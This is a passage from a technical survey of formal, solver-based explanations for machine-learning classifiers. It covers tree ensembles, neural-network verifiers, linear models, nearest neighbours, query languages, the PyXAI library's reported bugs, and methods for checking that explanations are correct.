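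Being able to list more majority reasons is less useful in practice. On the adult dataset, the completed runs found an average of 72,112 majority reasons per instance, with about 77 tests in each. Some of this length comes from redundant thresholds. In the paper's small example, a majority reason contains both "x1 ≤ 2" and "x1 ≤ 3".

### The largest ensembles and what makes them slow

The largest forest that Izza and Marques-Silva explained, a letter-recognition model, has 100 trees of depth 8 and 44,304 nodes in total. Computing a minimal reason took 1.6 seconds on average and 6.9 seconds at most. The largest boosted ensembles in the MaxSAT experiments, for the vowel and texture datasets, have 550 trees, but these trees are much shallower. Neither study includes ensembles with thousands of deep trees.

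More classes make explanations slower to compute, since each extra class is another alternative to rule out. Izza and Marques-Silva report that their slowest runs were on datasets with many classes. The number of features determines how many checks the deletion loop needs, but a check can be very fast. In the boosted-tree experiments, a check took about 0.02 seconds for sonar and 0.9 seconds for vowels.

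The size of the formula does not reliably predict how long a check takes. The formula for spam has about 9,700 clauses and the one for pen-written digits about 60,000, yet a check takes about a quarter of a second for both. A spam check is a single optimisation, while a digits check can require nine. Timing a few instances is therefore better than estimating the time from the number of trees.

Some users need every minimal reason for many decisions. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, convert the forest once into a form that makes each later explanation fast. They first combine the trees into a logical circuit with a sorting network for the votes. This step scales well, taking at most 324 seconds for forests of 1,000 trees with a maximum depth of 4. To find the reasons, the program must then convert these circuits into decision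 graphs in which no path tests a value that earlier tests have ruled out.

That second step takes the most computation. It handled forests of 50 to 100 trees on 12 of 19 datasets. A forest of 25 trees for recognising wines took 53 minutes per class and produced graphs with 2.6 million nodes, while 100 trees trained on a simple logical function took half a second and produced graphs with 22 nodes. The complexity of the function the forest computes therefore matters more than the number of trees.

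For a thyroid dataset, both studies trained 100 trees of depth 4 with about 2,100 nodes. Ji and Darwiche took 37 minutes to convert each class. Listing all the sufficient reasons for a decision then took 0.03 seconds on average. The SAT method requires no preparation and finds one minimal reason in 0.13 seconds. The computers and programs differ, but at these speeds the SAT method could explain about 17,000 decisions in the time it takes to convert one class. Conversion is therefore mainly useful for an auditor who needs complete lists, and even these can be slow to compute. In a forest of only 16 trees over 34 radar features, the average decision had 761 minimal reasons, and listing them took 77 seconds.

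## Neural networks, linear models and nearest neighbours

The deletion and hitting-set loops used for tree ensembles work for any classifier with a program that can decide whether some completion changes the class. For a large neural network, a single check can take too long. In a linear model, choosing the features is easy but computing the exact probabilities is hard. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the check can become hard when the number of neighbours rises from one to three.

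### A neural network as a set of constraints

A neural network consists of layers of units. In the networks discussed here, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces a negative result with 0. This replacement, called a ReLU, is the only nonlinear step. The last layer computes a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

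In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues wrote such networks as mixed-integer linear programs. For a unit with weighted sum a, the program has two variables y and s, both at least 0, and a binary variable z. The constraints are

a = y − s, if z = 1 then y ≤ 0, if z = 0 then s ≤ 0.

One of y and s must therefore be 0, so y equals a when a is positive and 0 otherwise, which is the unit's output. To check a set of features, the program fixes their values and requires the network to predict a different class. The set is sufficient exactly when these constraints have no solution. An SMT solver can also handle the same constraints.

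Each binary variable can double the number of cases, so twenty units give about a million combinations, although a solver can rule out many of them at once. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), an overview of the field, reports that scalability has been a major limitation since these first results.

### Restricting the explanation to a neighbourhood

Most recent work on large networks uses a weaker definition of a sufficient reason, in which the open features may take only values within a distance ε of the instance's own. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) shows that checking sufficiency then becomes a search for an adversarial example, a small change to the input that alters the class. The deletion loop can use any tool that always decides correctly whether one exists, with one call per feature.

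Many fast tools sometimes fail to determine whether an adversarial example exists. They are still useful if they never wrongly report that there is none. The loop keeps a feature whenever the tool gives no answer, so the result is sufficient within the neighbourhood but may contain superfluous features.

A neighbourhood guarantee covers only changes of up to ε. If pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and ε = 0.25, an open black pixel may turn dark grey but not white, so the guarantee doesn't cover an extra white stroke drawn there. Likewise, a loan explanation that lets income vary by 2,000 doesn't cover an applicant who earns 10,000 more.

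The length of a reason also depends on ε. Every set that is sufficient for a large ε is sufficient for a smaller one, so reducing ε never lengthens the smallest reason. If no change within the neighbourhood alters the class, the empty set is sufficient. This shows that the decision is stable, but not which features it depends on. Explanation lengths are therefore comparable only for the same network and the same ε.

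### How a verifier answers a query

A network verifier computes a lower bound on the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive bound proves that the class cannot change. Otherwise, the verifier searches for a counterexample and splits the problem into two cases, one where a chosen ReLU outputs 0 and one where it passes its input on unchanged.

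Suppose the margin is 0.5 + h1 − h2, where h1 and h2 both equal the ReLU of x2, and x2 lies between −1 and 1. The true margin is always 0.5, but bounding the two units separately gives a lower bound of 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. Splitting at x2 = 0 gives the exact margin, because both units output 0 on one side and x2 on the other, so they cancel. Large networks may need very many such splits, and practical verifiers stop at a time limit.

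### Checking a smaller network first

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) reduces the computation needed for each check by merging units that behave similarly. The smaller network outputs a range for each class that contains the original network's score. If the ranges show that a set of features is sufficient for the smaller network, that set is also sufficient for the original. If they don't, the program looks for a counterexample that also works on the original network. If it finds none, it splits some merged units and tries again.

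Their example has three input features, three hidden units and two classes. A simplified version of the calculation gives these ranges for an instance of class 2.

| Features kept | Hidden units merged | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | all three | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 |
| 3 | all three | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 |
| 3 | the first two | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 |

The ranges in the second row overlap, so the smallest network cannot be used to prove that feature 3 is sufficient. Separating the third unit narrows the ranges enough to prove it.

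On images of handwritten digits (MNIST), this method reduced the average time per explanation from 208 to 122 seconds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the time fell from 31 to 20 minutes, and on GTSRB traffic signs it fell from 6.5 to 2.8 hours. With a limit of 100 seconds, the digit explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method. Without a time limit, both methods reach the same minimal reason.

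The guarantee matters here because explanations found by sampling are often not sufficient. Anchor took about a second or less per image, but its explanations were sufficient for only 25 per cent of the digits, 17 per cent of the traffic signs and 3 per cent of the photographs.

### Opening many features at once

Making fewer calls also saves time. VeriX+, a method from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), tries to open half of the remaining features in one call. If the class is still guaranteed, they all stay open. Otherwise, VeriX+ divides them into smaller groups.

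Testing each feature separately, in parallel, and opening all those that pass would be faster still, but it is unsound. For f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1,1,1), opening either x1 or x2 alone is safe, but opening both allows class 0.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by adding up the features' effects. It computes linear bounds on the network once and uses them to calculate the most that each open feature could help each rival class. It can open any group of features whose total stays within the margin for every rival.

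In one of their examples, the margins are 10 against class 1 and 20 against class 2.

| Feature | Most it can help class 1 | Most it can help class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

A greedy rule opens C first, because it uses the smallest share of any margin, and then A. Together they use 5 of the margin of 10 and 11 of the margin of 20. Adding B would raise the 5 to 12, which exceeds the margin of 10, so B stays fixed for now. The program then recomputes the bounds, which may be tighter now that the open features are known, and tries again.

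The next table compares the method with VeriX+ on four networks, using ε = 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. In a convolutional network, each early unit takes input from a small patch of the image.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
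| Signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

The gain in speed is clear, but the explanations are not always shorter, as the third row shows. The final VeriX+ run removes the remaining superfluous pixels, and on three of the four networks there were hardly any. The networks are also small, with only 20 hidden units in each of the fully connected ones. Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a deeper residual network for CIFAR-10, which they say exact methods cannot handle. Such explanations are sufficient within the neighbourhood but not necessarily minimal.

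### The largest networks

The largest network explained with such guarantees so far appears to be one in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025). It has seven layers, 17.2 million parameters and about 230,000 ReLUs. At this size, the verifier often fails to resolve a query within its 60-second limit.

The standard loop treats an undecided pixel as part of the explanation and keeps it fixed in later checks. De Palma and colleagues instead put it on a separate list and let it vary in later checks, which gives the search for counterexamples more freedom. The final explanation consists of the undecided pixels and those for which the verifier found a counterexample.

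| Network and images | Standard loop | New loop | Pixels with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, digits | 248 pixels, 45 min | 255 pixels, 10 min | 160 |
| 3 layers, photographs | 461 pixels, 2.5 h | 462 pixels, 19 min | 210 |
| 7 layers, digits | 452 pixels, 4.0 h | 457 pixels, 74 min | 207 |
| 7 layers, photographs | 731 pixels, 7.1 h | 733 pixels, 1.8 h | 467 |

The standard loop found no counterexamples on these networks. It kept each pixel in its explanations only because the verifier could not decide whether the pixel could be dropped, so nobody knows how many of them are superfluous. The new loop gives more information, but its counterexamples don't prove that a pixel is indispensable, because they may also change undecided pixels, which the final explanation fixes.

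The figures for the larger network are averages over only three images, and the network was trained in a way that made it unusually easy to verify. The digit images have 784 pixels, so an explanation of 457 pixels covers more than half. De Palma and colleagues call the standard explanation of one digit too large to be meaningful, and find that the pixels with counterexamples indicate a recognisable change to another digit.

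### Linear models

A linear model gives class 1 if the weighted sum of the features is at least a threshold t. To check exactly whether a set of features is a sufficient reason, a program sets each feature outside the set to its least favourable value and computes the sum. Finding a smallest reason is also easy. The program scores each feature by the size of its weight, positive if the feature's current value supports the decision and negative if it counts against it. It then adds features from the highest score down until the class is guaranteed.

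Subercaseaux and colleagues give an example with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1 and t = 5. The instance (1,0,0,1,1) has a weighted sum of 6, so it is in class 1. The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1, so the order starts with x1, x3 and x4.

| Features kept | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 1/4 |
| x1 | 1/2 |
| x1, x3 | 7/8 |
| x1, x3, x4 | 1 |

In a linear model, if all completions are equally likely, the top-scoring features give the highest probability of keeping the classification for any given number of features. This makes it easy to find the sets to consider, but counting exactly how many of their completions keep the classification is #P-hard. Subercaseaux and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time algorithm computes the size of a linear model's smallest δ-sufficient reason unless #P-hard counting is also tractable. In a decision tree, computing the probability for a given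 set is quick, but choosing the set is hard.

Sampling can replace exact counting except when a probability is very close to δ. Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore relax the task. The user gives δ and a tolerance ε, which here refers to probability, not a neighbourhood. The algorithm must return a smallest δ*-sufficient reason for some δ* between δ − ε and δ + ε. It chooses δ* at random from this range, then uses binary search and sampling to find the number of features needed. Because δ* is random, it is unlikely to be close enough to one of the true probabilities for sampling to give the wrong answer.

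For d features and a failure probability of γ, the running time is proportional to d/(ε²γ²), apart from logarithmic factors. This is polynomial but can still be slow. With 500 features, ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of up to 3 per cent, this means about 300 million random completions at each of about nine steps.

The program needs far fewer completions if the result does not have to be a smallest reason for any particular δ*. It can estimate each probability to within ε/2 and accept a set whose estimate is at least δ − ε/2. The result is no larger than the smallest δ-sufficient reason, and its true probability is at least δ − ε. For 500 features and ε = 0.1, about 1,500 completions per step are enough for 99 per cent confidence.

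A small change in δ can greatly change the length of a reason. In another example by Subercaseaux and colleagues, a model has 1,000 features and a threshold of 1,250. The first feature has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and every feature of the instance is 1. Guaranteeing the classification requires fixing the first feature and any 250 of the others, 251 in total. But if only the first is fixed, a random completion has about 500 of the others at 1 and almost never fewer than 250, so the classification stays the same with a probability of more than 0.999999.

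The sorting rule depends on the features being independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. If a feature with a large weight nearly always has the instance's value, fixing it adds little, and a feature with a smaller weight may be a better choice. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave this case open.

### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives a new input the majority class of the k closest ones. Showing those examples can explain a decision, but this helps little if each has hundreds of features. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) analyses sufficient reasons for these classifiers instead. For binary features, the distance between two inputs is the number of features in which they differ.

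With one neighbour, the check is easy. For each stored example of the opposite class, a program gives every open feature that example's value and checks whether the example is then the nearest. No other completion needs checking, because changing an open feature to the example's value brings the input one step closer to that example and at most one step closer to any other. If the example was the nearest before the change, it still is afterwards.

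With three neighbours, the prediction changes only if at least two of them belong to the opposite class, and those two examples may have different values for the same open feature. There is no longer a single best completion to try, and the check becomes coNP-complete.

| Features and distance | Check, 1 neighbour | Check, 3 or more | Smallest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, number of differences | polynomial | coNP-complete | NP-complete for 1, Σ₂ᵖ-complete for 3 or more |
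| Real, straight-line distance | polynomial | polynomial for fixed k | NP-hard |
| Real, sum of differences | polynomial | coNP-complete | NP-hard |

For straight-line distance, "closer to this example than to that one" is a linear inequality, so linear programming can do the check. However, the check must consider every group of examples that could form a majority. With 500 examples of each class, it may take 500 linear programs if the classifier uses one nearest neighbour, but about 62 million if it uses three.

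The hardness proof for smallest reasons uses vertex covers, sets of vertices that include at least one end of every edge in a graph. For a graph with three vertices and edges 1–2 and 2–3, the instance is (0,0,0). Its class contains the examples (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and the opposite class contains one example for each edge, (1,1,0) and (0,1,1). Fixing x2 = 0 is sufficient because vertex 2 covers both edges. Fixing only x1 = 0 is not, since vertex 1 does not cover edge 2–3 and the completion (0,1,1) has the opposite class.

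Barceló and colleagues used a SAT solver and integer quadratic programming to compute explanations for nearest-neighbour classifiers with k = 1. On datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples, this took under two minutes, even for some explanations that are NP-hard to find. In one example, the smallest change that turns a handwritten 4 into a 9 affects 13 of 784 pixels. They describe these experiments as preliminary.

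### The number of calls and the cost of each

The total time is roughly the number of solver calls multiplied by the average time per call. In the digit experiments by De Palma and colleagues, when the program tests the 784 pixels one by one, an explanation takes 183 seconds for a network with 20 hidden units (0.23 seconds per pixel) and 7,980 seconds for the seven-layer network (about 10 seconds per pixel).

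Testing pixels in groups reduced the time to 65 seconds for the small network but increased it to 9,165 seconds for the large one. In the large network, most pixels stay in the explanation, so group tests usually fail and waste time. A faster search for counterexamples, which starts from the previous near miss and varies only the newly opened pixel, helped more. Combined with switching to single pixels after the first failure, it reduced the time to 4,447 seconds.

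| Classifier and task | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Small neural network, many features | number of calls |
| Large neural network | time per call |
| Linear model, exact reason | neither, since sorting is enough |
| Linear model, δ below 1 | random completions per estimate |
| One nearest neighbour, minimal reason | neither, since each check is fast |
| One nearest neighbour, smallest reason | number of candidate sets |
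| Three or more neighbours, binary features | time per check |

Multiplying the time of one early check by the number of features gives a first estimate of the time needed to compute a minimal reason. For neural networks, this estimate is usually too low because later checks leave more features free to vary, which loosens the bounds and slows the verifier.

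## Choosing a tool and checking its answers

Most people who need explanations will use existing software instead of implementing these algorithms themselves. They can choose a library, which offers a fixed set of explanation types, or a query language, in which the user describes the explanation they want and a program translates that description into solver calls. Either can return a wrong answer, so anyone who has to vouch for an explanation should check it independently.

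### Writing the question as a query

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2024), in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees*, define a query language for trees with Boolean features and two classes. This query gives the smallest sufficient reason for an instance u:

min[ SR(u, x), y ≺ z ]

The letters u, x, y and z stand for instances or partial instances. SR(u, x) means that x is a sufficient reason for u, and y ≺ z means that y fixes fewer features than z. The answer is a sufficient reason x for u that fixes as few features as possible. For f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) and u = (1,1,1), the answer is x1 = 1. A user who wants any minimal reason replaces ≺ with ⊂, where y ⊂ z means that y fixes only some of the values that z fixes.

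The first solver call finds a sufficient reason of any size. Each later call looks for one with fewer features, until the solver proves that none exists. Each of these calls that succeeds removes at least one feature, so n features require at most n + 2 calls. Every call solves an ordinary SAT problem, because the program can express SR(u, x) leaf by leaf without listing completions.

Users can also define their own orders for comparing reasons, such as one that ignores gender, and the number of improvements stays polynomial. An order in this language can treat two features differently only if the query's parameters or the partial instances give them different values. If a series of improvements contained two partial instances with the same number of features of each kind, some reordering of the features would turn the first into the second. Repeating that reordering would eventually lead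 back to the first, which would then have to be better than itself, which is impossible. Each combination of counts can therefore occur only once, and for a fixed query there are only polynomially many combinations.

The language is most useful for questions that no standard algorithm covers. For example, SR(u1, x) AND SR(u2, x) describes a reason that two decisions share. For f, the instances (1,1,1) and (0,1,1) share the minimal reason {x2, x3}, although the smallest reason for (1,1,1) is {x1}.

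Arenas and colleagues tested their program on trees trained on random data, with 1,000 to 4,000 nodes and 50 to 300 features. Finding a smallest reason took up to roughly 15 seconds and between about 10 and 22 solver calls. Finding the fewest changes that alter the class took up to roughly 30 seconds, although the linear-time algorithm described earlier answers the same question. A dedicated algorithm is therefore the better choice for a standard question. The program doesn't support every query in the language, because the general method for translating basic conditions is impractically slow and programmers have to write an encoding for each new condition.

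### Extending the language beyond trees

The 2024 language replaced an earlier one called FOIL, which could not express "smallest reason". FOIL can test whether an input has class 1 and whether one partial instance contains another, but it cannot compare the sizes of two partial instances. Consider a function that is 1 if all the features in block A are 1 or all the features in block B are 1. At the instance where every feature is 1, the minimal reasons are A and B. B is a smallest reason if the blocks are equally large, but not if B has one more feature than A. Neither block contains the other, so testing containment between them doesn't show which is larger. *ExplAIner* includes a proof that a formula with k nested quantifiers cannot distinguish blocks of different sizes once both have at least 3^k features. Any FOIL formula for "smallest reason" therefore gives a wrong answer for some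 tree.

*ExplAIner* also extends the approach to other Boolean models, provided a program can check in polynomial time whether all completions of a partial instance have class 1, and whether all have class 0. Horn formulas, CNF formulas with two literals per clause and some kinds of circuit meet this requirement. Random forests don't, because the check is coNP-complete for them.

For these models, a fixed number of SAT calls is enough to check a proposed answer to any fixed query. Finding an answer can be harder, and for some queries even polynomially many SAT calls are not enough, under a standard assumption. Polynomially many calls are enough for queries of the form min[...]. These theorems don't include running times, so the 2024 experiments remain the best guide to speed.

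### A library for trees and ensembles

*PyXAI* (2024), by Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, presents a Python library for explaining decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. It can import models from scikit-learn, XGBoost and LightGBM. For each type of model, PyXAI offers sufficient reasons, contrastive explanations and "direct reasons", which are read directly from the path or paths the instance follows. It also offers majority reasons for forests and tree-specific reasons for boosted trees, both of which may contain superfluous features.

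PyXAI is actively maintained. Its developers last updated the code on 11 March 2026, according to the French government's software catalogue, code.gouv.fr. Version 2.0.0 renames several functions and parameters, so scripts written for older versions may need changes. The catalogue lists only 39 stars and four forks on GitHub, which suggests that relatively few people would notice an error.

### Solving with many-valued features

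A SAT encoding usually represents a feature with k values by k Boolean variables, exactly one of which is true. Preventing every pair of variables from both being true takes k(k−1)/2 clauses, or 2,016 for 64 values. A sequential counter needs far fewer clauses but adds k−1 variables.

Binarisation can also make simple conclusions harder to derive. Suppose X and Y each have the values 1 to 4. One clause requires X to be 2 or 4, and another requires either X to be 1 or 3, or Y to be 1 or 2. Together, they imply that Y is 1 or 2. The solver Dsat, which Zhang and colleagues designed for many-valued variables, derives this immediately. With either Boolean encoding, every clause has at least two literals, so a standard solver has to guess a value before it can derive anything.

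On random formulas whose variables have 64 values, Dsat took about 0.1 seconds on average, compared with about 10 seconds for the Boolean solver CaDiCaL. Zhang and colleagues also converted circuits for random forests into CNF, which makes later explanations easier to compute. For 30 trees trained on a thyroid dataset, Dsat made the conversion about ten times faster. They did not measure how long it takes to find a smallest reason for a single decision. Dsat's advantage shrinks when features have few values, and it lacks many of CaDiCaL's techniques, so it is worth trying mainly when features have dozens of values.

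### Errors found in PyXAI

Audemard and colleagues describe PyXAI's explanations as faithful because the library works from the model itself. They are faithful only if the library's copy of the model behaves exactly like the original. In 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva published a paper on bugs in PyXAI, and the developers replied in *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*.

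The developers confirmed that PyXAI handled tied votes in two-class forests incorrectly, which sometimes led to wrong explanations. For example, suppose a deployed forest has two trees, the first voting for the value of x1 and the second for the value of x2, and assigns ties to class 0. Software that assigns ties to class 1 would accept {x1} as a sufficient reason for (1,1), although the forest assigns (1,0) to class 0. The developers fixed the error and consider such cases infrequent.

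They attribute the other reported errors to different definitions. In their example, a patient is 25 and has not had a certain vaccine, and the classifier's decision is positive for anyone who is

- over 5 and at most 30, or
- over 5 and unvaccinated.

If a reason must fix features to exact values, "aged 25" is the only minimal reason. PyXAI instead computes minimal sets of the model's tests, so "over 5 and unvaccinated" also counts as minimal. Huang and co-authors counted such answers as not minimal. Both definitions are legitimate, as PyXAI's developers say, but a user has to know which one the software uses before checking its output. According to the developers, two incorrect contrastive explanations in Huang and co-authors' paper appear only when the user omits the domain constraints. Users should therefore declare the type of every feature before requesting explanations.

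PyXAI's *Release Notes* describe another error, which arose when XGBoost changed how it stores the base score, a starting value that the model adds to the trees' scores. With XGBoost versions after 1.7.3, PyXAI could give wrong predictions and explanations. PyXAI 2.0.0 fixes this and an error in handling discrete features in LightGBM models. Updating a learning library can break an explainer that used to work, so users should repeat their tests after every update.

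### Comparing the encoding with the deployed model

The first test is to compare the explanation software's predictions with the deployed model's on as many real inputs as possible. This would probably reveal a wrong base score, but some differences affect only a few inputs and need their own test cases.

- **Voting rules.** Suppose three trees give class 1 probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. A majority vote gives class 0, but a forest that averages the probabilities, as scikit-learn's does, gives class 1.
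- **Ties.** Test inputs on which the votes or scores are equal. An odd number of trees rules out ties in a two-class majority vote.
- **Rounding.** A model that stores inputs as 32-bit numbers turns 0.1 into about 0.1000000015, which fails the test "at most 0.1" if the threshold is more precise. Test values on and just beside each threshold. For boosted trees, require the score to stay away from zero by more than the possible rounding error.
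- **Missing values.** Boosted-tree programs often send missing values down a default branch, which they choose separately for each node. A missing age can then pass the test "at least 30" in one tree and fail "at least 18" in another. Domain constraints exclude this combination, so the explanation doesn't cover it. The encoding should treat "missing" as an extra value, or the explanation should state that it applies only to complete inputs.

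The user can also test a finished explanation by fixing the features in the reason, filling in the others at random and running the deployed model. If 3,000 random completions all leave the class unchanged, the share of completions that change it is below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This test can reveal a bad encoding, but it cannot prove that a reason is sufficient.

### Checking the reason itself

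| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Walk the tree with only the reason's features fixed | insufficient reasons | superfluous features; a wrong copy of the tree |
| Try to drop each feature | superfluous features in exact reasons | a shorter reason with other features |
| Check a solver's proof that no shorter reason exists | errors in the solver | errors in the encoding |
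| Compare with brute force on small models | wrong definitions and encodings | errors that occur only in large models |

For a single tree, the walk takes linear time and a few lines of code. That code should read the tree from the deployed model's file and share no code with the encoder, so that the same mistake doesn't affect both. Testing whether each feature can be dropped takes one more walk per feature.

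To check independently that a reason is sufficient for an ensemble, the user needs a second solver or a proof from the first. Minimality is easier to check. For each feature in the reason, the software can supply an input that agrees with the instance on the reason's other features but gets a different class, and the user only has to run the deployed model on these inputs.

To prove that a k-feature reason in a tree is the smallest, the user can have a SAT solver search for one with at most k−1 features. If none exists, solvers such as CaDiCaL and Kissat can write a proof, which a separate and much simpler program checks step by step. The tree for the four-vertex graph has the reason {x1, x2}. A formula for a one-feature reason contains the clauses

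p1, (p2 OR p3 OR p4), (NOT p1 OR NOT p2), (NOT p1 OR NOT p3), (NOT p1 OR NOT p4).

The proof derives NOT p2, NOT p3 and NOT p4 from p1, which contradicts the second clause. But such a proof is only about the formula. If the encoder adds a clause that wrongly excludes some short reasons, the proof is still valid, but the claim about the tree may be false.

Sometimes a simpler argument is enough. Every sufficient reason must contain a feature from each difference set, so if no two of k difference sets share a feature, every reason has at least k features. In the four-vertex tree, {x1} and {x2, x3, x4} are difference sets with no shared feature, so every reason has at least two features.

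The same argument works for ensembles, with counterexamples in place of leaves. For the heart disease patient in the section on forests, one counterexample differs from the instance in {x3} and another in {x1, x2}. These sets don't overlap, so two runs of the forest are enough to prove that no single feature is sufficient. The argument can't always prove that a reason is smallest, because a smallest reason can contain more features than there are sets in any non-overlapping collection.

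The best way to test the encoding is to compare its answers with those from brute force. For an instance with n features, brute force checks every set of features and all its completions in 3^n steps, which is about 59,000 for n = 10. Comparing the answers on thousands of small random models would expose mistakes such as an off-by-one error in a counter. The tests should cover ties, features with several thresholds, and classifiers that give every input the same class, for which the smallest reason is empty.

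### Choosing a method

Published tests of solver methods mostly use fairly small models. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (November 2026), a study of contrastive questions, uses boosted ensembles with 50 trees per class and a maximum depth of 3 or 4, and neural networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. Each explanation had a time limit of five minutes. For a larger model, it is best to time a few instances first.

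In the table, "tree" means a decision tree that tests one feature per node, and the probabilistic methods assume independent features.

| Model | Question | Structure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | minimal exact reason | any | deletion with tree walks |
| Tree | smallest exact reason | monotone | shortest list from the leaves of the same class |
| Tree | smallest exact reason | at most about 20 leaves of one class | search over sets of those leaves |
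| Tree | smallest exact or δ-sufficient reason | split number up to about 10 | dynamic programming over shared features |
| Tree | smallest exact reason | none of the above | SAT solver with doubling search |
| Tree | minimal δ-sufficient reason | monotone | deletion, restarting after each removal |
| Tree | short δ-sufficient reason | at most about 16 features on the path | score every subset of the path |
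| Tree | short δ-sufficient reason | longer paths | deletion or greedy selection |
| Tree | fewest changes that alter the class | independent Boolean features | count changes from the leaves up |
| Tree with Boolean features | unusual combination of conditions | any | query language |
| Multivariate tree | minimal exact reason | tests from one tractable group | deletion with the matching path check |
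| Multivariate tree | minimal exact reason | other tests | deletion with a SAT or mixed-integer solver |
| Random forest | minimal exact reason | majority vote | deletion with a SAT solver |
| Random forest | quick sufficient reason | majority vote | majority reason |
| Boosted trees | minimal exact reason | any | deletion with a MaxSAT solver |
| Tree ensemble | smallest exact reason | any | hitting-set loop with two solvers |
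| Neural network | sufficient reason within a neighbourhood | any | deletion with a network verifier |
| Linear model | smallest exact reason | Boolean features | sort the features by score |
| Linear model | short δ-sufficient reason | uniform Boolean features | sort by score, then sample |
| Nearest neighbour | minimal exact reason | one neighbour | deletion with a check of each opposite example |
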